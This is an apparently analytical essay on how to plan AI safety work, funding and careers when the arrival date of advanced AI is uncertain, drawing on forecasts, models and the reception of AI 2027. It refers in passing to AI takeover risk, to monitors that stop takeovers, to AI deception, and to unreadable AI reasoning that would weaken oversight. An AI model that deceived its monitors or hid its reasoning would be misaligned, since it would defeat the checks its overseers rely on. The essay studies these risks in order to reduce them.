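| 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| 20% | 30% | 7.5% | 12% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 45% | 37% | 39% | 23% |
| 20% | 90% | 60% | 66% | 27% |
| 50% | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 86% |

Delaney's claim can be false even when overall risk is low. The total risk is 10% in both the first and third rows, but in the third row the risk is the same at every date, so the early scenario accounts for only 20% of the total. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, most of the danger lies in the early scenario only if the risk is more than four times as high there than if AI arrives later.

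High overall risk, however, can rule out the claim that most of the danger comes from early arrival. If early arrival has a 20% probability, it can't contribute more than 20 percentage points of risk, even if it makes catastrophe certain. Someone who accepts that probability and puts the total risk above 40% must therefore think that most of the danger comes from late arrival. Pessimists can still believe that catastrophe is more likely if AI arrives early, but they have less reason to treat early arrival as the main source of danger, regardless of whether anyone can reduce the risk there.

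The risk would have to halve about every three years to fall from 30% in 2027 to 5% in 2035. Taylor and MacAskill don't estimate how fast takeover risk falls, and McAleese's line falls far more slowly. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but this doesn't settle how fast the risk will fall, because the rating covers models it has already built, not the more powerful ones people fear.

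## Whether effort counts for more in the more dangerous scenario

Even if AI is more dangerous when it arrives early, a planner needs to know how much of the danger a given amount of effort can remove. Greenblatt expects most kinds of work to achieve more where the danger is greater. But this depends so heavily on the kind of work and the overall level of risk that two people with the same forecast can reach opposite conclusions.

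Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and an 80% chance of arriving late. A project that would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if AI arrives early lowers the overall risk by 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points. A project that would lower the risk by only half a point if AI arrives late lowers the overall risk by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points, so it does twice as much good.

The total risk in a scenario only sets an upper limit on how much risk people can remove. As Forethought points out, a safer scenario therefore leaves less for them to do. That limit may matter to a government or a whole research field, but someone who might lower the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point won't reach it, whether the total is 30% or 5%.

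### Three ways effort can work

The level of risk matters more if it changes how much an hour's work achieves. Suppose a monitoring system stops one in ten of the AI takeovers that would otherwise succeed. It lowers the risk of takeover by three percentage points if that risk is 30%, but by only half a point if it is 5%. For work like this, what an hour achieves is proportional to the risk, so the early scenario should get a weight equal to its share of the total danger.

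Other work improves one of several things that must all go right. Perhaps humanity survives only if researchers learn to align AI, the leading company uses their method and no rival releases an unsafe system first. Raising the chance of one step by a tenth, say from 70% to 77%, also raises the chance of survival by a tenth. That takes it from 10% to 11% in a dangerous scenario and from 60% to 66% in a safer one, so the same work adds six times as much to the chance of survival in the safer scenario.

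*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue that Yudkowsky published in 2017, presents a third model, which combines these effects. A security expert hears about a company building drones to buy and sell goods, whose boss sees no need to worry about security. The expert puts the odds against a secure product at 1,000,000 to 1, and thinks tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success would be five times as high but still round to zero. If the project had started with a 15% chance, she says, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or even 80%.

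In this model, effort moves the log-odds of success. If *P* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, the log-odds are

*L* = ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)), which gives *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)).

The graph of *P* against *L* is a logistic curve, which is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope is *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.09 when *P* is 0.1 or 0.9, and 0.25 when *P* is 0.5. A small effort therefore raises the chance of success about 2.8 times as much when that chance is 50% as when it is 10% or 90%.

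The table shows how much weight the early scenario deserves under each model if it has a 20% probability. The first three rows use pairs of risks from the earlier comparison of danger by date.

| Risk if early | Risk if late | Effort removes a fixed fraction of the risk | Effort improves one necessary step | Effort moves the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% | 53% |
| 45% | 37% | 23% | 18% | 21% |
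| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% | 9% |
| 99% | 90% | 22% | 2% | 3% |

On the logistic curve, optimists have more reason to work on the early scenario and pessimists on the late one. In the first row, effort does about 4.4 times as much good if AI comes early, because the 5% risk from late arrival leaves little room for improvement. In the third row, effort does less than half as much good if AI comes early, because that scenario is already close to hopeless. Assuming early arrival is more dangerous, effort does more good there only if the two risks add up to less than 100%.

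Under logarithmic returns, by contrast, only the total amount of effort matters, regardless of how hopeful someone is. The median guess of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues was that the late scenario will receive ten times as much total effort as the early one. If so, the early scenario gets 71% of the weight in every row.

We can also combine the two models by assuming that each doubling of total effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The value of an extra unit of effort is then proportional to *P*(1 − *P*)/*x*, where *x* is total effort. If the late scenario has ten times as much effort, the early scenario's weight rises from 53% to 92% in the first row, from 9% to 48% in the third and from 3% to 22% in the last. Even a pessimist may then have good reason to work on early arrival.

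Neglect doesn't make effort count for more if each researcher-year multiplies the odds of surviving advanced AI by the same factor, however many other people are working. Diminishing returns seem more plausible, since people usually find the easiest improvements first. But nobody has measured how effort affects those odds, and the dialogue offers a story about a badly run company rather than data.

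### Playing to your outs

In the model where effort improves one necessary step, each scenario's weight equals its share of the futures that turn out well. In the last row of the table, the early scenario has 20% of the probability but only 2% of the good outcomes. Some pessimists plan in much this way. They reason that if early AI will almost certainly kill everyone, they should prepare for the worlds in which humanity can still win, and AI comes late in most of those.

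This is a case of "playing to your outs", a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is a card that would still let a losing player win. Players who are far behind will usually lose if they only try to limit the damage, so it is better to identify an out and prepare for it, even if they are unlikely to draw it. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) applied the idea to AI risk, after Ladish's friend Eli Rose suggested it. Ladish mainly wanted to help pessimists stay motivated. He thought they should often look for outs, since they might not have any yet.

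In *When you plan according to your AI timelines*, Ladish (2023) gave a 70% chance that AI more powerful than human civilisation would arrive within 20 years. However, he guessed that if humanity did succeed in aligning such AI, it would most likely do so in about 30 years, and he gave that later date more weight in his strategy.

He didn't conclude that the work could wait. He expected that in more than 80% of the successful futures, people would have gained at least five extra years, either by agreeing to hold off or by using a limited AI system. Somebody would have to secure those years before AI became too powerful. Powerful AI may therefore arrive late in the surviving worlds because people acted early, and someone who prepares for late arrival and neglects early arrival may be neglecting the work that makes those worlds possible.

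Jackson Wagner replied that people should aim at the futures where humanity only just survives or only just fails, because effort matters most there, just as a vote matters most in a close election. This is a better rule than aiming at the typical good future, and it shows a weakness in applying the logistic curve to averages. Suppose early arrival carries a 50% risk because alignment is equally likely to turn out easy, with a 1% risk, or extremely hard, with a 99% risk. The slope at the average risk is 0.25, but the slope in either case is about 0.01. Effort would achieve roughly nine times as much in a late scenario where the risk was 10% however hard alignment proved to be. To compare dates, planners need to know how often the result will be close, and they can't learn that from an overall risk estimate.

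Several readers objected to Ladish's card-game comparison. A Magic player can often list every card that would win the game, but nobody can list every way humanity might survive AI, so people pursuing the one way they have thought of may ruin others they have overlooked. One reader added that if a player's outs (the ways they could still win) include the next few turns going better than expected, ordinary sensible play will usually beat gambling on a particular card.

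Pessimists may have missed ways for early arrival to go well. *Success without dignity* describes how developers could reach powerful but safe AI at roughly human level with little preparation, though it grants that this may be wishful thinking. If the chance of success after early arrival is 10% rather than 1%, effort there achieves about nine times as much on the logistic curve. The pessimist's case for work on late arrival therefore depends heavily on whether the chance is closer to 1% or 10%, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities well.

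### Which assumption is the convenient one

Ladish was answering Yudkowsky's April 2022 essay, which used the slogan "death with dignity". Yudkowsky thought humanity was almost certain to fail, and suggested that people measure their progress in log-odds so that even a tiny improvement would feel worth making. He also warned them not to plan as if a comforting falsehood were true just because nothing else could save them.

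His practical objection was that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Someone might assume that AI will come late, that governments will then agree to a pause and that a new alignment method will work. If these have independent chances of 80%, 20% and 20%, a plan that relies on all three fits about 3% of possible futures. Each assumption may have seemed reasonable when the person made it.

People differ in whether they are tempted to assume that advanced AI will arrive early or late. Late arrival is a convenient assumption for a pessimist who wants to keep some hope, and for a student or official who would rather not change plans. Early arrival is convenient for people at AI companies, because it makes their present jobs look especially important. It also gives people a reason to avoid thinking about the unfamiliar world of 2040, or starting an institution that might fail after ten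 years of work.

Which assumption leaves out more of the probability depends on the forecast. If the chance of early arrival is 20%, someone who assumes early arrival ignores the other 80%, while someone who assumes late arrival ignores 20%. If the chance is 65%, the top of the range Lifland and colleagues give for arrival before 2028, the person who assumes late arrival ignores more.

People can specialise in either scenario without making Yudkowsky's mistake if they multiply the benefit of their work by the scenario's probability and compare the result with their other options. A researcher who thinks AI has a 0.2 probability of arriving early may find that a project for that scenario is still her best option after this multiplication. She hasn't assumed that AI will come early, and she should still notice evidence that it won't. *Views on when AGI comes* recommends work that would save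 humanity if AGI came in 20 or 50 years, as well as work for the next ten.

### The last chance to influence events

The chance to reduce the risk from AI may mostly disappear before AI reaches the forecast milestone. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo says planners should care about the point at which people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. That point could come years before AI takes power or transforms the economy.

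He gives three examples. A company might still have a superhuman system safely confined, but have too little time to persuade others of the danger before they build their own. Weaker AI systems might make so much money that slowing development or keeping them out of powerful positions becomes politically impossible. Or AI might be good at little except persuasion, and leave governments and companies too divided to take any warning seriously. In the last case, forecasts of when AI will automate research would be a poor guide to the deadline.

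An earlier deadline matters most when time is already short. If the last chance to influence the outcome comes one year before advanced AI arrives, someone who expected to have two years loses half of that time, while someone who expected ten loses a tenth. If advanced AI arrives at the end of 2027, the last chance falls at the end of 2026, and new projects would start too late to affect the outcome, even though such an early arrival would be extremely dangerous and neglected.

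Kokotajlo adds that people may lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have begun. A gradual loss would be a reason to also start some of the work to prepare for late-arriving AI now, because the same effort would achieve less each year. Levin, however, expects people to still make some important decisions after AI becomes able to wipe out humanity.

The period before the decisive system may also bring new opportunities. Lizka, summarising an article written with Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut, thinks people too often imagine advanced AI arriving in a world much like today's. Earlier systems might create enormous political support for action, or make it possible to automate large research projects. People who hadn't prepared for these opportunities could waste them. Influencing how the earlier systems change the world may be one of the best ways to deal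 with the later danger.

### What different people can do in one, three and ten years

Whether a person can make the most difference in the most dangerous scenario also depends on how soon their work can have an effect. The table gives rough examples for people in four positions.

| Position | Within one year | Within three years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company | Tighten monitoring of current models; get an existing safety method into use | Test safety methods on several generations of models | Develop different alignment methods, if the company still leads |
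| Government | Write an emergency plan; use existing legal powers | Pass a law and train people to enforce it | Negotiate a treaty and build the means to verify it |
| New research group | Turn available techniques into detailed plans | Finish a research programme and persuade companies to use it | Establish a new field |
| University course | Teach officials and engineers who are already in post | Send the first students into junior jobs | See former students lead teams and teach others |

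Staff at AI companies have the most options in the first year because they already have access to the models, and they can also help establish norms. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord suggests that research that makes AI reasoning unreadable in exchange for better performance could be among the most harmful ever done. Companies already seem reluctant to give up readable reasoning. Researchers could strengthen this norm within months by refusing to work on such methods, and companies could later agree on shared standards.

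Officials can draft an emergency plan quickly, but a treaty needs much more thought. Ord recalls that when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their bomber fleets, someone eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks people find such solutions only after working on a problem for a long time, and complains that many who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have thought about it for less than a day. Some of that thinking could begin now with few resources, even though the treaty might take a decade.

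A new research group may spend most of its first year raising money and hiring. Forethought thinks detailed plans based on ready-to-use techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon, and a small group of experienced people might be able to produce such plans. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord lists founding a field and training students among the slow projects. A student who starts a three-year degree in autumn 2027 won't graduate until 2030, so ordinary degrees can do almost nothing about AI that arrives before 2028.

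Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer at a leading company could lower the risk by 0.010 percentage points if AI comes early and 0.002 points if it comes late. At a 20% chance of early arrival, the expected reductions are 0.0020 and 0.0016 points, so the engineer should slightly favour the early scenario. A lecturer whose students could lower the risk by 0.004 points if AI comes late, but not at all if it comes early, should plan the course for late arrival even if early arrival has a 65% chance. At that probability, though, the lecturer might do more good in another job.

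## What is lost by preparing early if AI arrives late

Delaney argues for early plans partly because people who prepare too soon can still change course, while those who prepare too late can't recover the lost years. *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay that defends acting on rough forecasts, suggests that this asymmetry could favour early dates. People who wrongly act on an early date risk embarrassment, lost legitimacy and damaged careers, but those who wrongly wait leave society without protection from mass unemployment and new weapons.

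But planners can also miss a late deadline. A research field that takes fifteen years to mature will be ready in 2041 if someone founds it now, or in 2043 if the founders first spend two years on emergency work. If AI arrives in 2042, that delay means the field will not be ready. The loss from preparing for early AI therefore depends on how much of the work stays useful, and on what people put off to do it.

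### How quickly work loses its value

Neither Delaney nor Greenblatt gives a figure for how much early work stays useful in a late scenario. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, guess at figures for a model of how fast funders should spend. They treat research as a stock of knowledge, skilled people and safe AI models. They treat influence over AI developers, through personal contacts or laws, as a separate stock that fades much faster. They put its half-life at 2.8 years, because the companies that safety advocates know may fall behind and new ones may appear.

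They guessed that only 1–30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI didn't come until 2050. Their main model uses a rate near the optimistic end of that range. The table applies their rates, compounded continuously, to work done in 2027. The last row comes from an alternative version of the model.

| Work done in 2027 | Yearly rate of loss | Value left in 2035 | Value left in 2045 |
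|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research, main guess | 3% | 79% | 58% |
| Research on current models, pessimistic guess | 12.1% | 38% | 11% |
| Influence over developers | 25% | 14% | 1% |
| Putting safety ideas into current systems | 50% | 2% | almost none |

Cook supplied these inputs and sometimes spent only five minutes on one, so the order of the rows is more credible than the percentages. The differences between rows still affect how much present effort should go to an early scenario. In the earlier illustration with logarithmic returns, a scenario with a 20% probability received 40% of present effort if an equal amount of effort would follow later. That share rises to 100% if 79% of early work stays useful, but only to about 46% if 14% does. Carry-over therefore supports early safety research much more strongly than early lobbying of AI companies.

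### What carries over, by type of work

Technical safety research probably carries over best, though some parts carry over better than others. Monitoring software for one company's 2027 models may be useless by 2035, but the engineers who built it will still know what kinds of deception to look for. Cook and Corlouer add that outdated research can make later work easier, for example by attracting talented people to the field.

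Domestic regulation has an advantage over personal influence because a law normally stays in force until someone repeals it. How useful it remains depends on how legislators write it. A duty to report serious accidents should still be useful in 2040, but a rule for models that use more than a fixed amount of computing power may by then cover thousands of harmless systems or miss dangerous ones that need less.

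For people who work on policy, the loss comes mostly from their choice of career. *The practical value of flawed models* suggests that someone who expects AGI within a few years might go into state politics or work with the current administration, while someone who expects it in thirty years might build up expertise in industry or at a federal institution. A compromise between the two could work poorly in either case, so the essay suggests that AI governance probably has no good plan that suits every date. This argument is more convincing for one person than for a whole field, where some people can work in state capitals and others in federal agencies.

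If AI arrives late, early work on a company's governance will still be useful only if it outlasts the company. If Anthropic is no longer a leading developer in 2040, its staff's trust in a particular outside evaluator will matter little. But methods for giving evaluators access without leaking secrets could spread to other companies, especially if governments require them.

Movement building suffers most when everyone turns to early work. Cook and Corlouer's alternative model has a stock of people, skills and trust that grows if funders leave it alone. Funders can also use it up on immediate work, which is termed "crunching". A movement that uses up its stock preparing for AI in 2027 may have little left in 2035. In the model, the recommended initial rate of crunching is at most about 3% of the stock a year if the median date for AI's arrival is 2040 or 2050, and between 5 and 10% if it is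 2030.

International agreements are harder to classify. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. Before the proposal's release, Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026) that writing such a scenario forces people to work out what rules it would need and how each party would try to get round them. That thinking should keep most of its value, even if diplomats have to start again with different governments. An agreement that delays AI is also designed to be useful if AI arrives late.

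### Slow projects and repeated postponement

We can use Ord's forecast to estimate how much value is lost by delaying a project that needs an early start, such as founding a research field. If we again spread the probability evenly between 2031 and 2038, a ten-year project that starts now has a 59% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. Starting two years later lowers that chance to 50%, which reduces the project's expected value by about 15%. That loss may be worth accepting in exchange for two years of urgent work.

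Much more is lost if people repeatedly postpone slow work because they expect AI soon. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2030 in November 2020, and in the record kept by the AI Futures Project it has stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 ever since. Anyone who followed his forecasts has had a reason to postpone slow work for six years in a row. In December 2022, when his median was 2027, a five-year project would have looked too slow, but if started then it would now be a year from completion.

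His forecasts may still have been reasonable, and the latest ones may be right. But someone who puts off a slow project should set a date for reconsidering it, or make sure someone else has started it.

### How fast funders should spend

Money is easier to save than time, so funders can choose between spending now and investing for later. Cook and Corlouer imagine a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year the funder spends *x* on research and *y* on influence, and the rest earns a return *r*. With their main guesses, money (*M*), research (*R*) and influence (*I*) change at these rates:

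- money: *rM* − *x* − *y*;
- research: *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*;
- influence: *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*.

The exponents give diminishing returns, so doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. The term *c* shrinks as more groups compete to influence AI developers, until influence costs fifty times as much as it did in 2015.

Research and influence combine into "preparedness", in which plenty of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. If AGI arrives in year *t*, the chance of success, *Q*(*t*), is a logistic function of preparedness. The funder maximises

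∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*,

where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of arrival at time *t*, and the last factor discounts later success by 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes.

The table shows the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030, followed by the gain in the discounted chance of success compared with spending a constant 4%. The difficulty levels correspond to a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

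| Difficulty | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% (gain 38%) | 18% (gain 18%) | 15% (gain 12%) |
| Medium | 30% (gain 39%) | 12% (gain 15%) | 10% (gain 12%) |
| Hard | 35% (gain 12%) | 8% (gain 6%) | 5% (gain 2%) |

The gains are relative, so a gain of 15% could mean a rise from 20% to 23%. They are also rough, and elsewhere the paper puts the gain for medium difficulty and a 2040 median at around 30%. The best schedule generally does 5–15% better than spending only the investment returns. In 2022, funders were spending at most 3% of their capital a year, below every rate in the table.

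Greater difficulty is a reason to save if AI is decades away, but a reason to spend faster if AI is expected in 2030. With decades left and success unlikely, a funder should save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the logistic curve. With AI expected in 2030, there isn't time to do that. Cook and Corlouer find that funders who expect early AI should only occasionally save for a late date instead. Saving can make sense for them if early success is almost hopeless, a few more decades of preparation would greatly improve the odds, and influence stays affordable or isn't very important.

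The funder can also do much better with a clear warning. If it learns that AGI is six months away and can spend 10% of its money in that time, its score rises by 36%. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, it rises by 56%. Yet the best plan in the model is then to spend more beforehand, rather than save more, probably because Cook and Corlouer assume that last-minute work achieves more where people already have research and influence to build on.

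Cook later tested the model with random values for nearly all of its roughly 40 inputs. The best constant rate was then 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, but the result suggests that the 35% figure depends on believing both that AI will arrive early and that the problem is hard.

### Why a similar model recommends slower spending

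Michael Dickens reached much lower spending rates in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In his model, a funder chooses once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and humanity survives if total research passes an unknown threshold before AGI arrives. If the median date for AGI is ten years away, the funder should spend about 5% of its money a year in the first decade and 1–2% after that. If the median is 2050, the rate peaks at 3%. If it is a century away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years.

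The difference arises mainly because Dickens gives the funder another use for the money. If AGI is safe, the funder receives a benefit equal to the logarithm of its remaining capital. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the funder spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes all of it. Cook and Corlouer's funder resembles the one in that draft because it cares only about making AGI go well. Dickens also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so his funder can wait without paying more later. Cook and Corlouer's funder faces rising prices for influence and does badly if it crams its spending into a few years.

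Dickens is right that charitable money has other uses, but his formula probably exaggerates their importance. It values survival by the logarithm of the charitable money left, and extinction at zero. Because the logarithm of one is zero, the formula implies that surviving with one unit of money left is no better than extinction. A real funder would spend its last dollar to prevent extinction. If safe superintelligence made the world extremely rich, leftover donations might matter even less.

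Both models support spending faster when AI is expected sooner, but neither was built for a median arrival date only one or two years away. Cook and Corlouer's earliest median was about eight years ahead when they wrote. Their reasoning suggests spending rates above 35% for shorter timelines, if there are good projects to fund.

### What fast spending costs

Suppose a funder has $1 billion that earns 8.5% a year. If it spends 5% a year, it will have about $1.3 billion after eight years. If it spends 30% a year, it will have about $140 million. But if it spends 30% for only two years, sees that AI is taking longer, and then returns to 5%, it will have about $760 million. That is a little over 40% less than if it had spent 5% throughout, though some of the research it paid for will still be useful.

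Saving money for later also has risks. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed the following month. Any money he had given to good projects, and that they had already spent, had at least paid for some work. That November, Cook added a test that allowed for the funder's capital to shrink.

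Much of the field's money is now in AI companies, whose shares would probably be worth most if AI came early. A donor who holds these shares is partly insured against early arrival but exposed to late arrival. The donor could reduce that exposure by selling some shares now and setting the money aside for slow projects, without slowing spending on urgent work.

### Naming a year: the reception of *AI 2027*

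People can also lose credibility by raising false alarms, and *AI 2027* is the best-known test of this. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2027 when work on the scenario began in early 2024. When it was published in April 2025, his median and Lifland's were both later than 2027, but Lifland told AXRP that moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The whole team still considered 2027 one of the likeliest years, and the scenario was mainly meant to represent Kokotajlo's view.

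AI 2027 reached far more people than its team expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues say almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. Lifland thinks the name made people focus on the date more than the team had anticipated. He was glad that many readers came to see early arrival as possible, but disappointed that so few produced good alternative scenarios.

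Critics objected to the title and to the forecast behind it. Yudkowsky thought the title sacrificed credibility for short-term attention. Another reader feared that by 2028 people would treat all of AI alignment like the prophecies that the world would end in 2012. The blogger titotal found serious faults in the forecasting model and warned against basing life decisions on it. Lifland accepted some of the technical criticisms, and corrections to the model were part of why he moved his median forecast two years later.

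The AI 2027 team correctly says that it never expressed confidence in 2027, but people remember titles better than probability distributions. Kokotajlo has said that, of the titles he considered, only "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better in hindsight. Lifland conceded that they should probably have made their uncertainty clearer at first, or taken the time to move the date.

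An early warning can be worthwhile even if it will probably turn out to be wrong. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives by the named date, *b* is the benefit of a correct warning and *c* is the cost of a false one, the warning is worth giving when

*c* < *b* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, so for the warning to be worthwhile, the harm from a false alarm had to be less than a quarter of the benefit of a correct one. At the 35–65% that Lifland and colleagues gave in November, the limit on that harm is between about half and almost twice the benefit. This calculation treats any miss as a complete failure, but few people who prepared because of the scenario will regret it if AI arrives in 2029.

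### Whether it was a false alarm

For most of 2025, AI progress seemed slower than the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his predicted date for AI doom. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, new data had raised the figure to about 75%.

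In November, however, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. This is compatible with the earlier result, which averages many measures of progress in 2025. The November result concerns only the process that drives everything else in the scenario, and it relies on METR's estimate for a single company.

So it was too early to call this a false alarm. Todd found that, over an 18-month period, someone could have forecast well by taking what AI companies' leaders predicted would happen in six months and expecting it in six to 18 months. Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that it would be wrong to dismiss people who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans, since many are well informed and some have impressive forecasting records.

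None of this proves that the scenario's date was right. Its writers are among those who now expect an automated researcher in 2027, and they headlined their new forecast with the claim that the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all". If it doesn't happen that year, the second announcement may hurt them more than the first. One commenter expected the damage to depend mostly on what AI can do by then. On this view, few people will care about the exact year if AI has clearly stopped looking like a normal technology, and if it hasn't, putting 2029 in the title wouldn't have helped either.

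### Early arrival as a reason to race

People can also use an early date to justify building AI as fast as possible. They may argue that if someone will create superintelligence within two years anyway, it should be a responsible company or a friendly government. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described this as roughly the plan at the leading American companies, which hope to get there before China and then "beat China". He said they had largely decided against some security measures, such as keeping research teams apart and strictly limiting access to model weights, because these would put them behind their rivals.

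Kokotajlo thinks ordinary competition for profit would push companies to race even without China. A company that spends $100 billion on data centres and makes it back will find investors for a trillion. The companies also didn't need outsiders to tell them that AI might come soon. When *AI 2027* appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues pointed out.

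This reply works less well for governments, which have been slower to take early arrival seriously. Kokotajlo expects them eventually to see a rival's intelligence explosion as a threat to their existence, much as they would see a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme. A vivid forecast might lead them to see it that way sooner. It might also persuade them to negotiate, and Axios's report does not show which lesson Vance drew. Cook and Corlouer mention a similar risk for funders, whose spending on AI safety could attract attention and speed up investment in AI itself.

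An early date justifies a race only if nobody can persuade or compel the other developers to stop. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown are not evidence that one is impossible, and Lifland and colleagues use their early forecast to call for a pause. Racing is also a poor choice if AI arrives late. A three-month lead gained in 2027 by neglecting security will hardly matter in 2040, but a rival could still be using the model weights it stole.

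### Personal costs

*The practical value of flawed models* considers the personal downsides of preparing for early AI mostly mild. People might save less for a few years or delay having children, and a talented computer science student might leave university to work for an AI safety organisation. The author thinks such a student will be fine, and that far more people do too little about AI than too much. The author gives no data on what happens to people who make these choices.

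Some of the choices are harder to reverse than the essay suggests. Someone who stops saving $10,000 a year for five years will have nearly $190,000 less 25 years after they resume, if their investments would have earned 5% a year after inflation. Some people who put off having children won't be able to have them later. A student who leaves university can often return, but one who depends on a scholarship or a student visa may not be able to.

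People do make financial plans around these dates. In February 2024, Kokotajlo said he expected to need his money within about three years, because he thought there was a 50% chance of AGI by then. Someone with the same forecast could act more cautiously, for example by taking a year's leave from a degree instead of dropping out. A person who gives up training, like the master's degree in Levin's example, also loses some of the value of their later work. They would be least effective if AI comes late, when they still have a long career ahead of them.
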